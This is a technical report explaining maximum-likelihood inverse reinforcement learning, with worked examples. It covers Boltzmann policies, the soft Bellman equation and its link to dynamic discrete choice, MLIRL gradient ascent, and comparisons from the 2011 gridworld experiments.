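# Maximum-likelihood and expectation-maximisation methods for inverse reinforcement learning

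## Recovering a reward from recorded behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from records of its behaviour. The agent may be a person, an animal or a machine. IRL represents the goals as a reward, a function that assigns a number to each action in each situation, so that the agent's behaviour makes sense as an attempt to collect a high total. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction, with an engineer specifying the reward first and then computing behaviour that scores well on it.

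*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives examples of people who have a log of decisions but cannot observe the reward behind them: a labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers, a health economist who wants to infer from physicians' treatment decisions how they trade off risk and benefit, and an engineer with logs of expert helicopter pilots. Maximum-likelihood methods choose the reward under which the logged decisions are most probable. Expectation-maximisation extends these methods to logs that lack important information, such as which of several goals the agent had on a given day.

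### The decision problem

Most of this work describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts. For a driver on the way to work, the *states* could be the junctions of a town, and the *actions* the turns available at each junction. The *transition probabilities* T(s′ | s, a) give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. For example, going straight on at a level crossing might lead to the far side nine times in ten and to a queue at the barrier the tenth time. The *reward* r(s, a) is the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s, and it is negative when the step is undesirable. The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ.

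"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If the amount of fuel in the tank affects where the driver can go, the state has to include the fuel level.

A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, or gives each action a probability there. A *trajectory*, or demonstration, is one recorded sequence of states and actions: one morning's drive. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward to expect after taking a in s and acting as well as possible from then on. It satisfies a recursion:

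Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

Value iteration, a standard procedure, starts from arbitrary values and applies this equation repeatedly until the values converge. The best policy then takes the action with the highest value in each state.

A town has too many junctions to estimate a separate reward for every turn at each one. Instead, each step is usually described by a few measured *features* φ, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, r(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a), where θ is the vector of *reward weights*. For example, a driver may care about minutes and traffic lights. The ring road takes 15 minutes and has no lights, while the route through the centre takes 11 minutes on average and has four. The weight on a minute is fixed at −1, and the weight on a light is −k. Discounting has little effect over such a short trip, so at the first junction the action value is −15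 for the ring road and −11 − 4k for the centre. A driver who minds a light as much as half a minute (k = 0.5) goes through the centre, which has a value of −13. If k = 2, the centre's value is −19 and the driver takes the ring road.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this linear form to write a policy's value as the weights multiplied by its *feature expectations*, the expected discounted totals of each feature under that policy. In the example these are (15, 0) for the ring road and (11, 4) for the centre. Two policies with the same feature expectations are therefore equally good under every choice of weights. The linear form requires someone to know the right features beforehand.

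### The inverse problem

Inverse reinforcement learning seeks the reward of an MDP, given its states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, together with a set of trajectories. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the answer as the reward that "best explains" the behaviour, but the meaning of "best" depends on the method. Their definition also assumes that the trajectories contain no observation errors, and the classical setting assumes that the analyst knows the transition probabilities exactly, though both assumptions often fail in practice.

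If the driver takes the ring road and is choosing the best route, −15 is greater than −11 − 4k, so k is more than 1. If the same driver accepts two extra lights on another trip to save three minutes, k is less than 1.5. Each choice gives an inequality, and a varied set of choices restricts the weights to a smaller region.

The problem still has many solutions, because different rewards can make the same actions optimal. Vroman (2014), in *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives the simplest example, a constant reward (such as all zeros), which makes every policy optimal and is therefore consistent with any recorded behaviour.

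### Likelihood and latent variables

If a bent coin has probability p of landing heads, a particular run of ten tosses with seven heads has probability p⁷(1 − p)³. This expression, treated as a function of p with the tosses held fixed, is the *likelihood* of p. It is about 0.0010 at p = 0.5, 0.0022 at p = 0.7 and 0.0005 at p = 0.9. *Maximum-likelihood estimation* chooses the p that maximises the likelihood. Taking logarithms turns the product into the sum 7 log p + 3 log(1 − p), whose slope, 7/p − 3/(1 − p), is zero at p = 0.7, the share of heads in the record.

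A maximum-likelihood estimate of 0.7 for a coin's bias means that p = 0.7 makes the observed tosses most probable. Calculating the probability that the bias really is 0.7 also requires a prior belief about coins. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir combined prior knowledge with the evidence of the actions to get a probability distribution over rewards. Maximum likelihood, by contrast, gives a single reward, with no indication of how many others fit nearly as well.

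For recorded behaviour, the weights θ replace p and the logged actions replace the tosses, but more steps connect them. In Vroman's account, the weights determine the reward, value iteration turns the reward into action values, and these determine a policy that gives each recorded action a probability. The likelihood of θ is the product of these probabilities over all the recorded steps. If the modelled driver always took the best turn, a single slip would have probability zero, and so would the whole record. Vroman therefore assumes a demonstrator who favours the better actions but sometimes takes a worse one.

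Now suppose there are two bent coins. For each round of ten tosses, someone picks one of them out of sight, and we record the heads and tails but not which coin was used. The coin's identity is a *latent variable*, something that affected the data but is absent from them. If we knew the identities, we could sort the rounds by coin and count the heads for each. Without them, we need the biases to sort the rounds, but we need sorted rounds to estimate the biases. Expectation-maximisation alternates between computing how probable each coin is for each round, given the current guess at the biases, and re-estimating the biases with the rounds weighted by those probabilities.

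Logs of behaviour often omit who was acting or what they were trying to do. The log of a shared car, for example, may not record who was driving, or whether that person was late for work or out for a Sunday drive. A single set of reward weights fitted to all the trips can then be a compromise between different preferences that matches none of them.

### Inferring the reward or copying the policy

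If the aim is only to make a machine drive like the driver, *behavioural cloning* is a more direct method. It fits a policy by supervised learning, with each recorded state as an input and the recorded action as the correct output. It needs no transition probabilities, planning or theory of what the driver wants. Vroman gives an example of it working, a 1992 project in which Sammut and colleagues fitted decision trees to the control actions of people in a flight simulator and obtained rules for taking off, levelling out and turning.

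A clone is weakest in states the expert never visited. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, use a route as their example. A clone can learn to turn right at a particular junction, but this doesn't tell it what to do at a junction the expert never visited, whereas a preference for fast roads with few stop signs applies there as well. Small errors also compound. A slightly wrong action leads to a slightly unfamiliar state, where the next action is more likely to be wrong, and the machine drifts away from anything in the training data. Gammelli and colleagues call this covariate shift. One remedy is to let the learner drive, ask the expert for the right action in each state it reached, and retrain on the enlarged data. Gammelli and colleagues report that this works well across many tasks, but it needs an expert who remains available, so it can't be done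 with only a fixed log of past decisions.

A reward can also have far fewer parameters than a policy. In one experiment, Abbeel and Ng used a grid of 128 by 128 cells with one feature for each block of 16 by 16. A tabulated policy for that grid has 16,384 entries, one per cell, while the reward has 64 weights. Data from one corner of a block help estimate the reward for the whole block, whereas copying the policy cell by cell gives no information about neighbouring cells.

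The case for learning the reward is stronger when the environment changes. Arora and Doshi argue that even a slight change in the transition probabilities can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward carries over. Suppose roadworks add a ten-minute queue to the ring road. The copied policy still takes the ring road. Under the inferred reward, the ring road is now worth −25 and the centre −11 − 4k, so the driver should switch to the centre if k is below 3.5. If the record includes both of the earlier trips, k lies between 1 and 1.5, so we can predict that the driver will switch. If it includes only the first trip, we know only that k is more than 1, so we can't predict the route. The argument for transfer therefore depends on how tightly the data constrain the reward.

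Some users want the reward itself. Ramachandran and Amir mention preference elicitation as one such use, and Kang's health economist also needs the reward, because even a perfect imitation of the physicians would leave their trade-off between risk and benefit implicit. A person can read and dispute weights on named features. These weights may also be hard to get any other way. Abbeel and Ng remarked that they could drive competently but did not believe they could write down the weights for driving well. Their method finds a policy whose feature expectations are close to the expert's, which guarantees nearly the expert's performance under the unknown reward, but they acknowledged that the reward it produces along the way may be wrong.

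### Origins

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem under the name inverse reinforcement learning. According to Arora and Doshi, he had models of human and animal behaviour in mind. He also sketched a solution, which Vroman summarises as writing the likelihood of the observed behaviour as a function of the reward parameters and using its gradient to improve them.

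Russell's next paper on the subject, *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), did not pursue the sketch. Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and characterised all the rewards that would make it so. To choose among these rewards they used linear programming, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. Their programme picks a reward for which any single-step departure from the observed policy loses as much expected reward as possible, with a preference for small rewards. They tested their algorithms on a five-by-five grid, a continuous version of it, and the "mountain car", a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. Vroman and three co-authors later returned to likelihood with MLIRL (2011), which climbs the gradient of the likelihood. Vroman considers it very close in conception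 to Russell's sketch.

For much of their history, econometrics and IRL worked on the same statistical problem using different terms. Econometricians started first. They call the model *dynamic discrete choice* and have been estimating it since Rust's work of 1987. Kang proves that their model and entropy-regularised IRL predict the same behaviour from the same rewards, provided both use the same scale and zero point for the random part of choice.

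### Three questions for the evidence

Experiments with these methods can test whether the fitted reward predicts what the agent will do, whether it is the agent's actual reward, and whether the algorithm found the weights with the highest likelihood. A method can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

Prediction can be measured by counting how often the fitted policy and the demonstrator choose the same action. Arora and Doshi point out that this count can mislead, since a disagreement in one crucial state may ruin the task. They prefer to measure the difference between the two policies' values under the true reward, which they call the inverse learning error. This requires knowing the true reward, so the measure can only be used in tests where the experimenters set the reward themselves.

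Comparing the fitted reward directly with the true one can also mislead, because the distance between two rewards does not reliably measure the difference in behaviour. Doubling every weight can put the fitted reward far from the true one without changing the best route. Drivers with k = 0.95 and k = 1.05 have almost the same reward, but the first goes through the centre and the second takes the ring road.

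The search for the best fit matters because, unlike in the coin example, there is no formula that gives it directly. Vroman calls an analytical solution for the weights intractable, so the algorithm has to start from a guess and increase the likelihood step by step, solving a planning problem along the way. When a fitted reward predicts badly, the model of the demonstrator may be wrong, or the search may have stopped at weights that are not the best fit.

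## From a reward to the probability of each action

Because demonstrators sometimes make mistakes, computing a likelihood requires a rule that turns action values into probabilities, giving good actions a high probability and bad ones a low but nonzero probability.

### The Boltzmann policy

The usual rule is the *Boltzmann policy*, which picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled value:

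π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The scale β, called the *inverse temperature*, sets how reliably the modelled demonstrator picks higher-valued actions. At β = 0 every action is equally probable, and as β grows the probability of the best action approaches 1. The odds of choosing a over b are exp(β(Q(s, a) − Q(s, b))), so the values affect the probabilities only through their differences.

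The commuter's best route changes from the centre (−11 − 4k) to the ring road (−15) when k rises from 0.95 to 1.05. Under a Boltzmann policy with β = 1, the same increase raises the probability of the ring road only from 0.45 to 0.55, and at k = 1.5 it is 0.88. The likelihood under this policy changes smoothly with the weights, so an algorithm can use the gradient to adjust them.

Vroman also justifies the rule on the grounds that it ties the variability in behaviour to the values of the actions, so that mistakes that lose little value are common and those that lose a lot are rare. Psychologists have used it as a model of human choice since Luce's work of 1959, although people depart from it in systematic ways. Economists call the same formula the multinomial logit, and machine-learning researchers often call it the softmax. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement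 Learning*, write it with a scale σ, which equals 1/β in this report, and use β for the discount factor, as economists usually do.

### The probability of a trajectory

A trajectory starts in some state s₀ and then alternates between the demonstrator's choices and the environment's responses. Its probability is the product of all of them:

P(trajectory | θ) = p(s₀) Π_t π_θ(a_t | s_t) T(s_t+1 | s_t, a_t)

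Its logarithm is

log P(trajectory | θ) = Σ_t log π_θ(a_t | s_t) + [log p(s₀) + Σ_t log T(s_t+1 | s_t, a_t)]

If the analyst already knows the transition probabilities, the bracket contains no θ, so it adds the same amount to the score of every candidate reward and cannot change which one scores highest. For example, a driver who goes straight on at the level crossing finds it clear nine times in ten, so observing this outcome multiplies the likelihood of every k by 0.9. The analyst can therefore fit the reward using only the first sum, added up over all the trajectories.

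The transition probabilities still affect the estimated reward through the action values. If the crossing were blocked half the time, going straight on would be worth less, and an analyst would need a different k to explain why a driver still chose it. An analyst who uses the wrong transition probabilities can therefore fit the actions well but estimate the wrong reward.

The analyst may have to estimate the transition probabilities from the same log. For this case, Rawat and Rust distinguish the full likelihood from the partial likelihood. The full likelihood includes the transition terms, and maximising it estimates the unknown parameters of the transition and choice probabilities together. The partial likelihood contains only the choice probabilities. A common shortcut is to estimate the transitions first, by counting what followed each action, and then maximise the partial likelihood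 as if those estimates were exact.

### Eight choices out of ten

The smallest useful example has one state and two actions, L and R, and ends after one action, so each action's value is its reward. Someone faces this choice ten times and picks L eight times. Dynamic discrete choice also covers this case. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that it reduces to the classical logit model of a single decision when the discount factor is zero.

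Let d = r(L) − r(R). The probability of L is p = 1 / (1 + exp(−βd)), and the log-likelihood is

8 log p + 2 log(1 − p)

As with the bent coin, the best p is 0.8. The odds of L over R are then 4 to 1, so exp(βd) = 4 and βd = ln 4 = 1.386. With β = 1, the best-fitting reward difference is therefore 1.386, which gives a log-likelihood of −5.00. With no preference (d = 0), the log-likelihood is −6.93. The difference of 1.93 means that the recorded sequence is about seven times as probable with d = 1.386 as with d = 0.

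The log-likelihood is rather flat near its peak. It is −5.13 for a reward difference of 1 and −5.27 for a difference of 2, so ten choices hardly distinguish a mild preference from one twice as strong.

With β = 2, a reward difference of d = 0.693 gives the same p and the same log-likelihood of −5.00, because the choices determine only the product βd. The analyst therefore cannot tell a steady chooser with a weak preference from an erratic one with a strong preference, and has to fix either β or the size of the reward by convention. Adding a constant to both rewards also leaves the fit unchanged, so rewards of 11.386 and 10 fit exactly as well as 1.386 and 0.

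### Valuing a choice that is still to come

In longer tasks, an action's value includes the rewards the demonstrator will collect afterwards, so calculating it requires a value for choices not yet made. The ordinary recursion uses the value of the best next action. Ramachandran and Amir kept this recursion in their Bayesian method and applied a Boltzmann policy to the resulting values. Rawat and Rust regard this combination as internally inconsistent. It describes someone who plans as though every later choice will be perfect but then chooses noisily at each step, making errors they didn't account for when planning.

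The *soft Bellman equation* takes the noise into account by replacing the maximum with a log-sum-exp:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ_a exp(β Q(s, a))

Suppose the demonstrator will choose between L and R at the next step, with values 1.386 and 0 and β = 1. The larger value is 1.386, but V is ln(e^1.386 + e^0) = ln(4 + 1) = 1.609. Two quite different accounts of the demonstrator explain the extra 0.223.

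**An entropy bonus.** In the first account the demonstrator likes to keep behaviour varied. The entropy of a set of action probabilities q is H(q) = −Σ_a q_a log q_a. It is zero when one action is certain and largest when all are equally probable. At every step the demonstrator receives the reward plus H/β, and maximises the discounted total. If V(s′) is the best total available from the next state onwards, the problem in state s is to choose the probabilities q that maximise

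Σ_a q_a Q(s, a) + H(q)/β

The probabilities must add up to 1, so at the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot increase the objective. Q(s, a) − (log q_a + 1)/β must therefore have the same value for every action. Hence log q_a equals βQ(s, a) plus a constant, which gives the Boltzmann policy. Substituting this policy into the objective cancels the average value and leaves (1/β) log Σ_a exp(β Q(s, a)). In the example, the average value is 0.8 × 1.386 = 1.109 and the entropy is 0.500, which add up to 1.609.

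**Random utility shocks.** In the second account, the demonstrator always takes the best action, which is the one with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a). The term ε(a) is a random shock that each action a receives before each choice, and only the demonstrator sees it. It might reflect the driver's mood or a remark on the radio. The shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, which has a single peak and a longer tail on the right. The probability that a shock is below x is exp(−exp(−β(x − m))), where m is chosen so that the average shock is zero.

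Independence allows us to multiply these probabilities. The chance that every action's total is below x is

Π_a exp(−exp(−β(x − m − Q(s, a)))) = exp(−exp(−β(x − m − V(s))))

with V(s) as in the soft Bellman equation. The best total therefore has the same Gumbel distribution as a single shock, moved up by V(s), and its average is V(s). The same algebra gives the choice probabilities. Whatever the winning total x happens to be, the chance that action a produced it is proportional to exp(β Q(s, a)), so the analyst again sees a Boltzmann policy. In the example, the shock to R exceeds the shock to L by more than 1.386 two times in ten. The person takes R only on those occasions, when it really is better, and so expects more than the 1.386 that L alone would bring.

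These two derivations, which Kang carries out for β = 1, are the basis of the equivalence between dynamic discrete choice and entropy-regularised IRL. Because the models are equivalent, a record of behaviour, however long, cannot show which of them produced it. If the shocks have a non-zero average, all the values shift by the same constant and the policy does not change. Other researchers had already recognised the equivalence for tasks of fixed length, and Mai and Jaillet (2020) extended it to tasks without an end in *A Relation Analysis of Markov Decision Process Frameworks*.

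The two choices of R mean different things under the two accounts. With private shocks, R was the right choice for that person on those days, whereas with an entropy bonus, the person chose R for variety. Rawat and Rust see no clear economic reason why people should care about the entropy of their own policy. They mention work by Matejka and McKay in which entropy measures the cost of acquiring information about the options, but that model covers one-off decisions, and extending it to sequences would require tracking what the person has learned so far. The shock account requires shocks to be independent from one step to the next, an assumption that fails if a bad mood lasts all morning. Rawat and Rust call both this assumption and the Gumbel shape restrictive, and say they are used for convenience, because normally distributed shocks, for instance, give no closed formula.

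The log-sum-exp also gives a state extra value for offering more actions. Suppose action X leads to a state with one action, action Y leads to a state with two, and every reward is zero. With the maximum in the recursion, X and Y are equally probable, so the single path through X has probability 1/2 and each path through Y has 1/4. Rawat and Rust use the term label bias for this tendency to give paths with fewer branches more probability even though the total rewards are equal. With the log-sum-exp, β = 1 and negligible discounting, the state after Y has value ln 2, Y has probability 2/3, and all three paths have probability 1/3. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the analyst listed the actions. The extra value is plausible if the two actions after Y are different streets, but it is an artefact if they are two lanes of the same street.

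### The average that MLIRL uses

MLIRL, the gradient-ascent algorithm that Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, introduced, uses neither the maximum nor the log-sum-exp. It values the next state by averaging the action values, weighted by the Boltzmann probabilities:

V(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) Q(s, a)

This is the entropy version without the bonus. The demonstrator expects its later choices to be noisy and counts the resulting losses, with nothing to offset them. For L and R the average is 1.109, which is below the maximum, whereas the log-sum-exp is above it. The two recursions agree on one-off choices like the 8-in-10 example but can give different rewards when fitted to the same longer trajectories.

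Babeş-Vroman and colleagues chose the average because it makes the likelihood differentiable, and noted that other choices would also work. They ran 100 rounds of value iteration with β = 0.5. A fixed number of rounds always gives a definite result, but they left open whether the procedure converges over an infinite horizon.

The recursion need not converge, and it may have more than one solution. Asadi and Littman (2017), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, published what they believed to be the first example. Their problem has two states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.98. At β = 16.55 the recursion has two *fixed points*, sets of action values that satisfy it exactly. SARSA, an algorithm that learns values from experience, kept moving between the two without settling. Value iteration moved extremely slowly in the region between them, and from some starting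 values an update moved it further from both.

An even smaller problem shows how two answers can arise. A person can stay, which pays 0.2 and brings back the same choice, or leave, which pays nothing and ends the task. Let γ = 0.98 and β = 1. Leaving is worth 0, and the value of staying satisfies

Q(stay) = 0.2 + 0.98 × π(stay) × Q(stay)

One solution is Q(stay) = 0.52. At that value the person stays with probability 0.63, so the payments soon stop, and staying is indeed worth only about 0.52. Another solution is Q(stay) = 9.98, where the person almost never leaves and the payments go on long enough to be worth that much. Each forecast of future behaviour justifies itself. Value iteration from zero reaches the first solution, and from 5 it reaches the second. (A third solution, at 2.99, separates the two, and value iteration moves away from it.)

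The reward alone therefore no longer determines the likelihood. With exactly the same reward, a record of ten stays in a row has probability 0.009 under the first solution and over 0.999 under the second. Starting from zero and stopping after a set number of rounds restores a single answer, in effect by giving the demonstrator a finite horizon. Multiple solutions also require a long horizon. In this stay-or-leave problem, a discount factor of 0.9 leaves only one solution, whatever the reward for staying.

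Song, Parr and Carin (2019), in *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator*, proved that even when the iteration does not converge, the values end up no higher than the optimal ones and no more than a calculable distance below them. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boltzmann Softmax Updates*, showed that the eventual error is at most log(number of actions) / (β(1 − γ)), provided the rewards are not tiny. For the stay-or-leave problem this bound is about 35, but the best possible value is only 10, so the bound is of little use at low β and high γ. They also showed that the iteration converges if β rises without limit as it runs, but it converges to the ordinary optimal values, which again describe a demonstrator who plans as though later choices will be perfect.

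### Why the log-sum-exp has one solution

The recursions differ in how much a state's value changes when its action values change. The table gives this sensitivity, per unit of a small change, at L = 1.386 and R = 0 with β = 1.

| Value of the next state | Result | Effect of raising L | Effect of raising R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1.386 | 1 | 0 |
| Log-sum-exp | 1.609 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Boltzmann-weighted average | 1.109 | 1.022 | −0.022 |

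Raising the value of L in the Boltzmann average also makes the person choose L more often, so the average can rise by more than L did. With two actions, this happens whenever the better one has a probability above about 0.78. Raising the value of R can lower the average, because the person then chooses L less often. If L rises and R falls by the same small amount, the average moves by 1.044 times that amount, and a discount factor of 0.98 is not enough to cancel the amplification.

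The log-sum-exp cannot amplify changes in the action values, because its derivatives with respect to those values are the choice probabilities, which are never negative and add up to 1. Kang gives a short proof that holds for changes of any size. Suppose two sets of action values differ by at most Δ everywhere. Each exponential then differs by a factor of at most exp(βΔ), and so does the sum. Taking the logarithm and dividing by β gives a difference of at most Δ. Averaging over next states cannot enlarge this difference, and discounting multiplies it by γ.

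One round of soft value iteration therefore brings any two sets of values closer together, to at most γ times their previous distance. Such a map is called a *contraction*. If there were two fixed points, a round would leave both unchanged, so the distance between them would stay the same, which is possible only if it is zero. The same argument shows that the iteration converges from any starting point. In the stay-or-leave problem, the only solution is Q(stay) = 10.00. Convergence can still be slow. At γ = 0.98, it takes about 340 rounds to guarantee that the initial error has shrunk by a factor of a thousand.

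Asadi and Littman proposed replacing the Boltzmann average with mellowmax, which is the log-sum-exp minus log(number of actions)/β. They proved by a similar argument that it has a single fixed point. If every state has the same number of actions, the subtraction lowers all the action values by the same constant and leaves the Boltzmann policy unchanged. If the number varies, mellowmax removes the bonus for states with many actions.

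Because the soft Bellman equation has a single solution for each set of reward weights θ, each θ gives one value of the likelihood. Rawat and Rust show that if the reward varies smoothly with θ, so do the soft action values, the choice probabilities and the likelihood. The likelihood therefore has a gradient at every θ, though each new θ requires solving the soft Bellman equation again.

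## Fitting reward weights by gradient ascent

MLIRL searches for the reward weights with the highest likelihood by taking small steps along the gradient, the vector of slopes of the log-likelihood with respect to each weight.

### The algorithm line by line

The inputs are an MDP without its reward, the features, the trajectories, a number of iterations M and a step size α_t for each iteration t. Each trajectory i also has a weight w_i, which records how often it occurred. (Fractional weights let a clustering method assign a trajectory partly to one goal and partly to another.) MLIRL then runs as follows:

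1. Choose random reward weights θ.
2. Compute the action values for θ by value iteration, and from them the Boltzmann policy π_θ.
3. Compute the log-likelihood L(θ) = Σ_i w_i Σ_(s,a) log π_θ(a | s), where the inner sum runs over the steps of trajectory i.
4. Replace θ by θ + α_t ∇L(θ).
5. Repeat lines 2 to 4 for M iterations and return the last θ.

Line 2 takes most of the time. With 100 rounds of value iteration per gradient step, 1,000 steps require 100,000 passes over every state and action. Exponentiating large action values can also cause overflow. Asadi and Littman avoid this in mellowmax by subtracting the largest value first. The same subtraction works for a Boltzmann policy because it leaves the action probabilities unchanged.

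Line 5 has no convergence test, so MLIRL stops after M iterations whether or not the weights have converged. Vroman tried several values of M and kept the one that gave the best results.

The gradient in line 4 is awkward to compute because changing θ alters the value of every later choice. Vroman's implementation therefore stores the derivatives of the values alongside the values and updates both in every round. For tasks of fixed length, *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) similarly computes the log-likelihood and its gradient together, in one backward pass from the last step.

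### The gradient of one recorded choice

The gradient has its simplest form under the soft Bellman equation, where the log-probability of an action is

log π(a | s) = β (Q(s, a) − V(s))

Differentiating the log-sum-exp gives an average of the derivatives of the action values, weighted by the choice probabilities:

∇V(s) = Σ_b π(b | s) ∇Q(s, b)

For a linear reward, the derivative of r(s, a) with respect to the weights is the feature vector φ(s, a). The derivative of the action value is therefore

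∇Q(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) Σ_b π(b | s′) ∇Q(s′, b)

This is the standard equation for the value of a fixed policy, with the features in place of the reward. Its solution, F(s, a), is the discounted total of each feature to expect after taking a in s and following π from then on. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reaches the same result for V by unrolling the recursion to the end of the task. Substituting F into the first equation gives

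∇ log π(a | s) = β [F(s, a) − Σ_b π(b | s) F(s, b)]

The gradient for one recorded choice is thus β times the amount by which the expected future features of the chosen action exceed their average over all the actions the policy might have chosen. If the reward is a neural network instead of a weighted sum, its gradient ∇r replaces φ and the rest of the derivation is unchanged.

For the commuter with k = 1 and β = 1, both routes have probability 0.5. The ring road has no traffic lights and the centre has four, so the expected number of lights under the policy is two. A recorded trip by the ring road contributes 0 − 2 = −2 to the slope for the weight on a light. The next step makes that weight more negative, which raises k. A trip through the centre contributes 4 − 2 = +2. If the driver takes each route half the time, the contributions cancel on average.

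Vroman proves in general that if the model's policy equals the demonstrator's, the expected gradient is zero. The true reward is therefore a stationary point of the algorithm, but so is any other reward that produces the same policy. Over a large record, the contributions to the gradient add up to the demonstrator's feature totals minus the policy's. *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the gradient for maximum entropy IRL in the same form.

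MLIRL itself uses the Boltzmann-weighted average, whose derivative has an extra part:

∇V(s) = Σ_b π(b | s) ∇Q(s, b) + Σ_b Q(s, b) ∇π(b | s)

The second sum appears because new weights also change how often the demonstrator will pick each action later. It equals β times the covariance, under the policy, between the action values and their derivatives. With the log-sum-exp, the entropy bonus changes by the opposite amount and cancels the second sum. For L = 1.386 and R = 0, the second sum adds 0.222 to L's probability of 0.8, which gives the earlier sensitivity of 1.022. Code that omits this sum does not follow the gradient of MLIRL's likelihood.

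### The first steps on eight choices out of ten

In the example with two actions, let θ be the reward of L, and fix the reward of R at 0 and β at 1. The only feature is 1 for L and 0 for R. If the policy picks L with probability p, each recorded L contributes 1 − p to the gradient and each R contributes −p. Eight of one and two of the other give

∇L(θ) = 8(1 − p) − 2p = 8 − 10p

At θ = 0, p is 0.5 and the gradient is 3. A step size of 0.1 moves θ to 0.3, where p is 0.574 and the gradient is 2.26. The next step moves θ to 0.526. The steps get shorter as p approaches 0.8, with θ at 1.21 after ten steps and 1.36 after twenty. The limit of θ is 1.386.

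With a step size of 2, θ jumps from 0 to 6, then to 2.05, 0.33 and 4.69, and never settles. The right step size also depends on the amount of data, because the log-likelihood is a sum over recorded choices. With 800 choices of L out of 1,000, the gradient at θ = 0 is 300, so a step size of 0.1 is far too large. Dividing the gradient by the number of recorded choices removes this dependence.

### The experiments of 2011

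Babeş-Vroman and colleagues first illustrated MLIRL on a five-by-five grid with a start, a goal and some puddles. The features indicated whether a cell was ground, puddle or goal. The data was a single trajectory, a shortest path to the goal that avoided every puddle. MLIRL assigned the highest reward to the goal and the lowest to puddles. Under the learned weights, the trajectory had a probability of 0.1662.

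The demonstrator may not have avoided the puddles on purpose, because the path could simply be one of many shortest paths, as Babeş-Vroman and colleagues acknowledge. But a penalty on puddles makes the puddle-free path more probable, so maximum-likelihood estimation will always produce one. In the same way, a single toss that lands heads gives an estimate of 1 for the coin's probability of heads. The path's reported probability of 0.1662 would be more informative alongside its probability under the best reward that ignores puddles, which the paper does not give.

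Suppose ten shortest paths lead to the goal and four of them stay dry. A person who ignores puddles takes a given dry path one time in ten, and a person who avoids them takes it one time in four. One dry trip therefore favours deliberate avoidance by a factor of only 2.5, and five would favour it by almost 100.

Their larger experiment used a grid of 16 by 16 cells, divided into 16 square blocks. Each block had its own feature and a randomly drawn reward weight. The agent could move in four directions, and 30% of its moves went in a random direction. The demonstrator followed the optimal policy for the true reward, and Babeş-Vroman and colleagues cut each trajectory off at 60 steps. They compared seven methods by the average true reward that the learned policies earned:

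- MLIRL;
- maximum entropy IRL;
- policy matching, which fits the demonstrator's action frequencies;
- Projection, a version of Abbeel and Ng's feature-expectation method;
- MWAL and LPAL, which look for a policy that outperforms the demonstrator;
- LPIRL, their own variant of LPAL, which also returns a reward.

With about 30 or more trajectories, MLIRL obtained more reward than the other six methods, and LPAL and LPIRL also did well. Methods that gave the recorded trajectories a higher probability generally obtained more reward too. Maximum entropy IRL did worse, which Babeş-Vroman and colleagues attributed to the short trajectories.

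The conditions were favourable. Every learner was given the 16 features used to build the true reward, and the learned policies were tested in the grid that had produced the data. Each result is an average over only five repetitions. The demonstrator also made no mistakes, which can make the best-fitting weights grow without limit. In that case, their size depends on the number of iterations.

MLIRL had beaten policy matching with β = 0.5, but the two methods tied for first place when Vroman reran the comparison with β = 0.75 for her 2014 thesis. She also replaced maximum entropy IRL with maximum causal entropy IRL, a later version suited to random transitions. The replacement gave its highest weight to the second-best block and assigned the recorded trajectories a log-probability of about −200. However, she ran it for 100 iterations and the other methods for 1,000, so the result may reflect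 the shorter run.

### Policy matching and the 2012 comparison

Policy matching predates MLIRL and is the method closest to it. Like MLIRL, the method in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (Neu and Szepesvári, 2012; first published in 2007) computes action values from reward weights, then a Boltzmann policy from those values. It minimises the squared difference between the policy's action probabilities and the demonstrator's observed action frequencies, giving more weight to states the demonstrator visited often.

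On the choice between L and R, maximum likelihood and policy matching both have their optimum at p = 0.8, but the search can progress at different speeds. At a starting point of θ = −5, where L has a probability of only 0.007, the slope of the log-likelihood is 0.79 per recorded choice. The slope of the squared error has a size of only 0.02 because it contains the factor p(1 − p). Policy matching therefore moves slowly when the current weights give a frequently recorded action a probability near zero. In a larger problem, where no weights fit every state, the two criteria can also lead to different weights. As the model's probability for a recorded action approaches zero, the log-likelihood falls without limit, while the squared error stays bounded.

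Neu and Szepesvári use the ordinary recursion, which takes the maximum over next actions. They prove that the action values have a derivative at almost every θ, even though the maximum has a kink wherever two actions tie. The derivative is again the expected future features, but under the policy that always takes the best action.

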